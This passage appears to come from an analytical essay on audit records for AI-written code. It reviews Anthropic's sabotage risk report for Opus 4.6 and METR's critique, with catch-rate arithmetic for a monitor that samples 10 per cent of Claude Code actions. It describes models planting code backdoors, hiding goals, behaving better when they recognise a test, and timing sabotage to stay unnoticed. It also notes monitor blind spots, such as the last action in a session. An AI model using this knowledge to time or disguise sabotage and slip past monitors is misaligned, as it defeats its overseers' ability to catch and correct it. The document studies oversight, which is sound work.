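Coverage is better than 10 per cent suggests, because the monitor also reads everything that came earlier in the session. If it selects actions at random, and the model takes nine more actions after planting a defect, the chance that the monitor reads the defect is

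1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

For the last action in a session, the chance is only 10 per cent.

In tests on 187 artificial sessions with subtle attacks, the monitor caught 91 per cent. It did slightly better on two smaller sets, and caught all five attacks that researchers had written into real sessions. The overall catch rate is unknown because Anthropic did not test the second model's filtering, or the whole process from a flag to a person reading it. The company reports that its monitors and staff had found no action in real use that would contribute significantly to any of the eight scenarios.

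The company argues that it doesn't need a high catch rate because catching even a small share of attempts would probably lead staff to search for the others. This reasoning, also used in the bracket example, depends on how many attempts there are. At a catch rate of 5 per cent, the chance of catching at least one attempt is 95 per cent if there are sixty, but only 18.5 per cent if there are four. The risk report classes code backdoors as sabotage that needs few actions.

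Anthropic argues that those few actions would have to be complex, and that Opus 4.6 is not subtle enough to carry them out without an obvious mistake. This is a reasonable argument about Opus 4.6, but it depends more on the model's limitations than on the records, so a more capable model would weaken it. Anthropic also did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations work after a first detection, and it warns that they may miss subtle misbehaviour that leaves no clear proof.

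### METR's agreements and doubts

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* assesses the report's 11 February version. METR saw the unredacted text and asked more than two dozen follow-up questions. It agreed with the overall rating and with the conclusion that code backdoors contribute little to the risk, and it found no important fault in the reasoning behind that conclusion.

METR's main doubt was about Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous hidden goals. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. METR was therefore uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide such goals. It added that it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

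Several of METR's recommendations concern the records. It suggested raising the share of Claude Code actions that the monitor checks from 10 per cent to nearly 100. It also recommended deliberately attacking the review of code changes to see what gets through, and using several different models for important reviews so that they don't all miss the same problems.

In the bracket project, reading all 2,000 contributions instead of 200 would raise the chance of finding at least one defect from 18.5 to 94 per cent, even if reviewers miss half of the defects they read. This assumes that each miss is independent, but a model that overlooks one swapped load may well overlook the other three for the same reason.

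Anthropic's risk ratings rose during the year. In February, its company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) repeated the rating "very low but not negligible". In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. The August report raised the rating to "low". ai.rud.is attributes the August increase mainly to the attacks in the UK institute's tests, and notes that Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

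METR also reviewed the August assessment, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can test whether the argument is coherent, but not whether the logs support it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

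### Deterrence and false comfort

Records might also prevent sabotage, because people are less likely to plant a defect if they expect to be caught. In the bracket project, the random audit finds at least one defect 18.5 per cent of the time. Suppose investigators could trace a defect to its author one time in five without good records and nine times in ten with them. The saboteur's chance of being identified would rise from about 4 to 17 per cent, which could deter an engineer who risks losing their career.

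The records would be a much weaker deterrent to someone like Jia Tan, who could abandon a false name, or to an intruder like the one in the dr0wned experiment. It is harder to say whether they would deter a model. Anthropic points out that a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead the company to restrict the model, retrain it or watch it more closely, so a model that plans ahead would have a reason to hold back. A model that misbehaves only in odd circumstances, or because of a hidden instruction in a file, may not weigh the consequences at all. Deterrence could also make sabotage harder to detect, since Anthropic concedes that a model trying to avoid being caught might act only in ways that stay unnoticed for months.

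The opposite worry is that good records make people careless. A reviewer who sees a valid signature, a named model and two approvals may read the contribution less closely. If this lowered the share of defects that the bracket's reviewers spot from 50 to 30 per cent, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 18.5 to

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.3)⁴ ≈ 0.115

The firm's audit would get worse even though its records had improved. Something like this already happens when people approve an agent's actions. Anthropic found that its employees were poor at catching harmful Claude Code commands, even simply disguised ones, probably because nearly all the commands they see are harmless. Most Claude Code users also let the tool change code without asking.

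thezvi's criticism of how late Anthropic noticed its models' attacks on real organisations applies here too. Part of the company's case in the August risk report is that a model attempting serious sabotage would have to think about it so much that a monitor would catch it at least once, which thezvi doubts. The comparison isn't exact, since the company had not been monitoring those tests the way it monitors its own staff's coding sessions.

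A complete record can give false comfort, so the firm shouldn't treat it as evidence that the work is sound, but records are still worth keeping. Without them, the firm would find R-12 and have no way to pick out the 40 contributions most likely to contain the rest. To guard against false comfort, the firm could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting 20 harmless ones, such as swapped loads in draft requirements, and removing them before anyone builds from the drafts. If the reviewers found ten, the firm could estimate, at 95 per cent confidence, that they catch between about 27 and 73 per cent of such errors. That range is wide, but a signature alone gives the firm no estimate of how many errors its reviewers catch.
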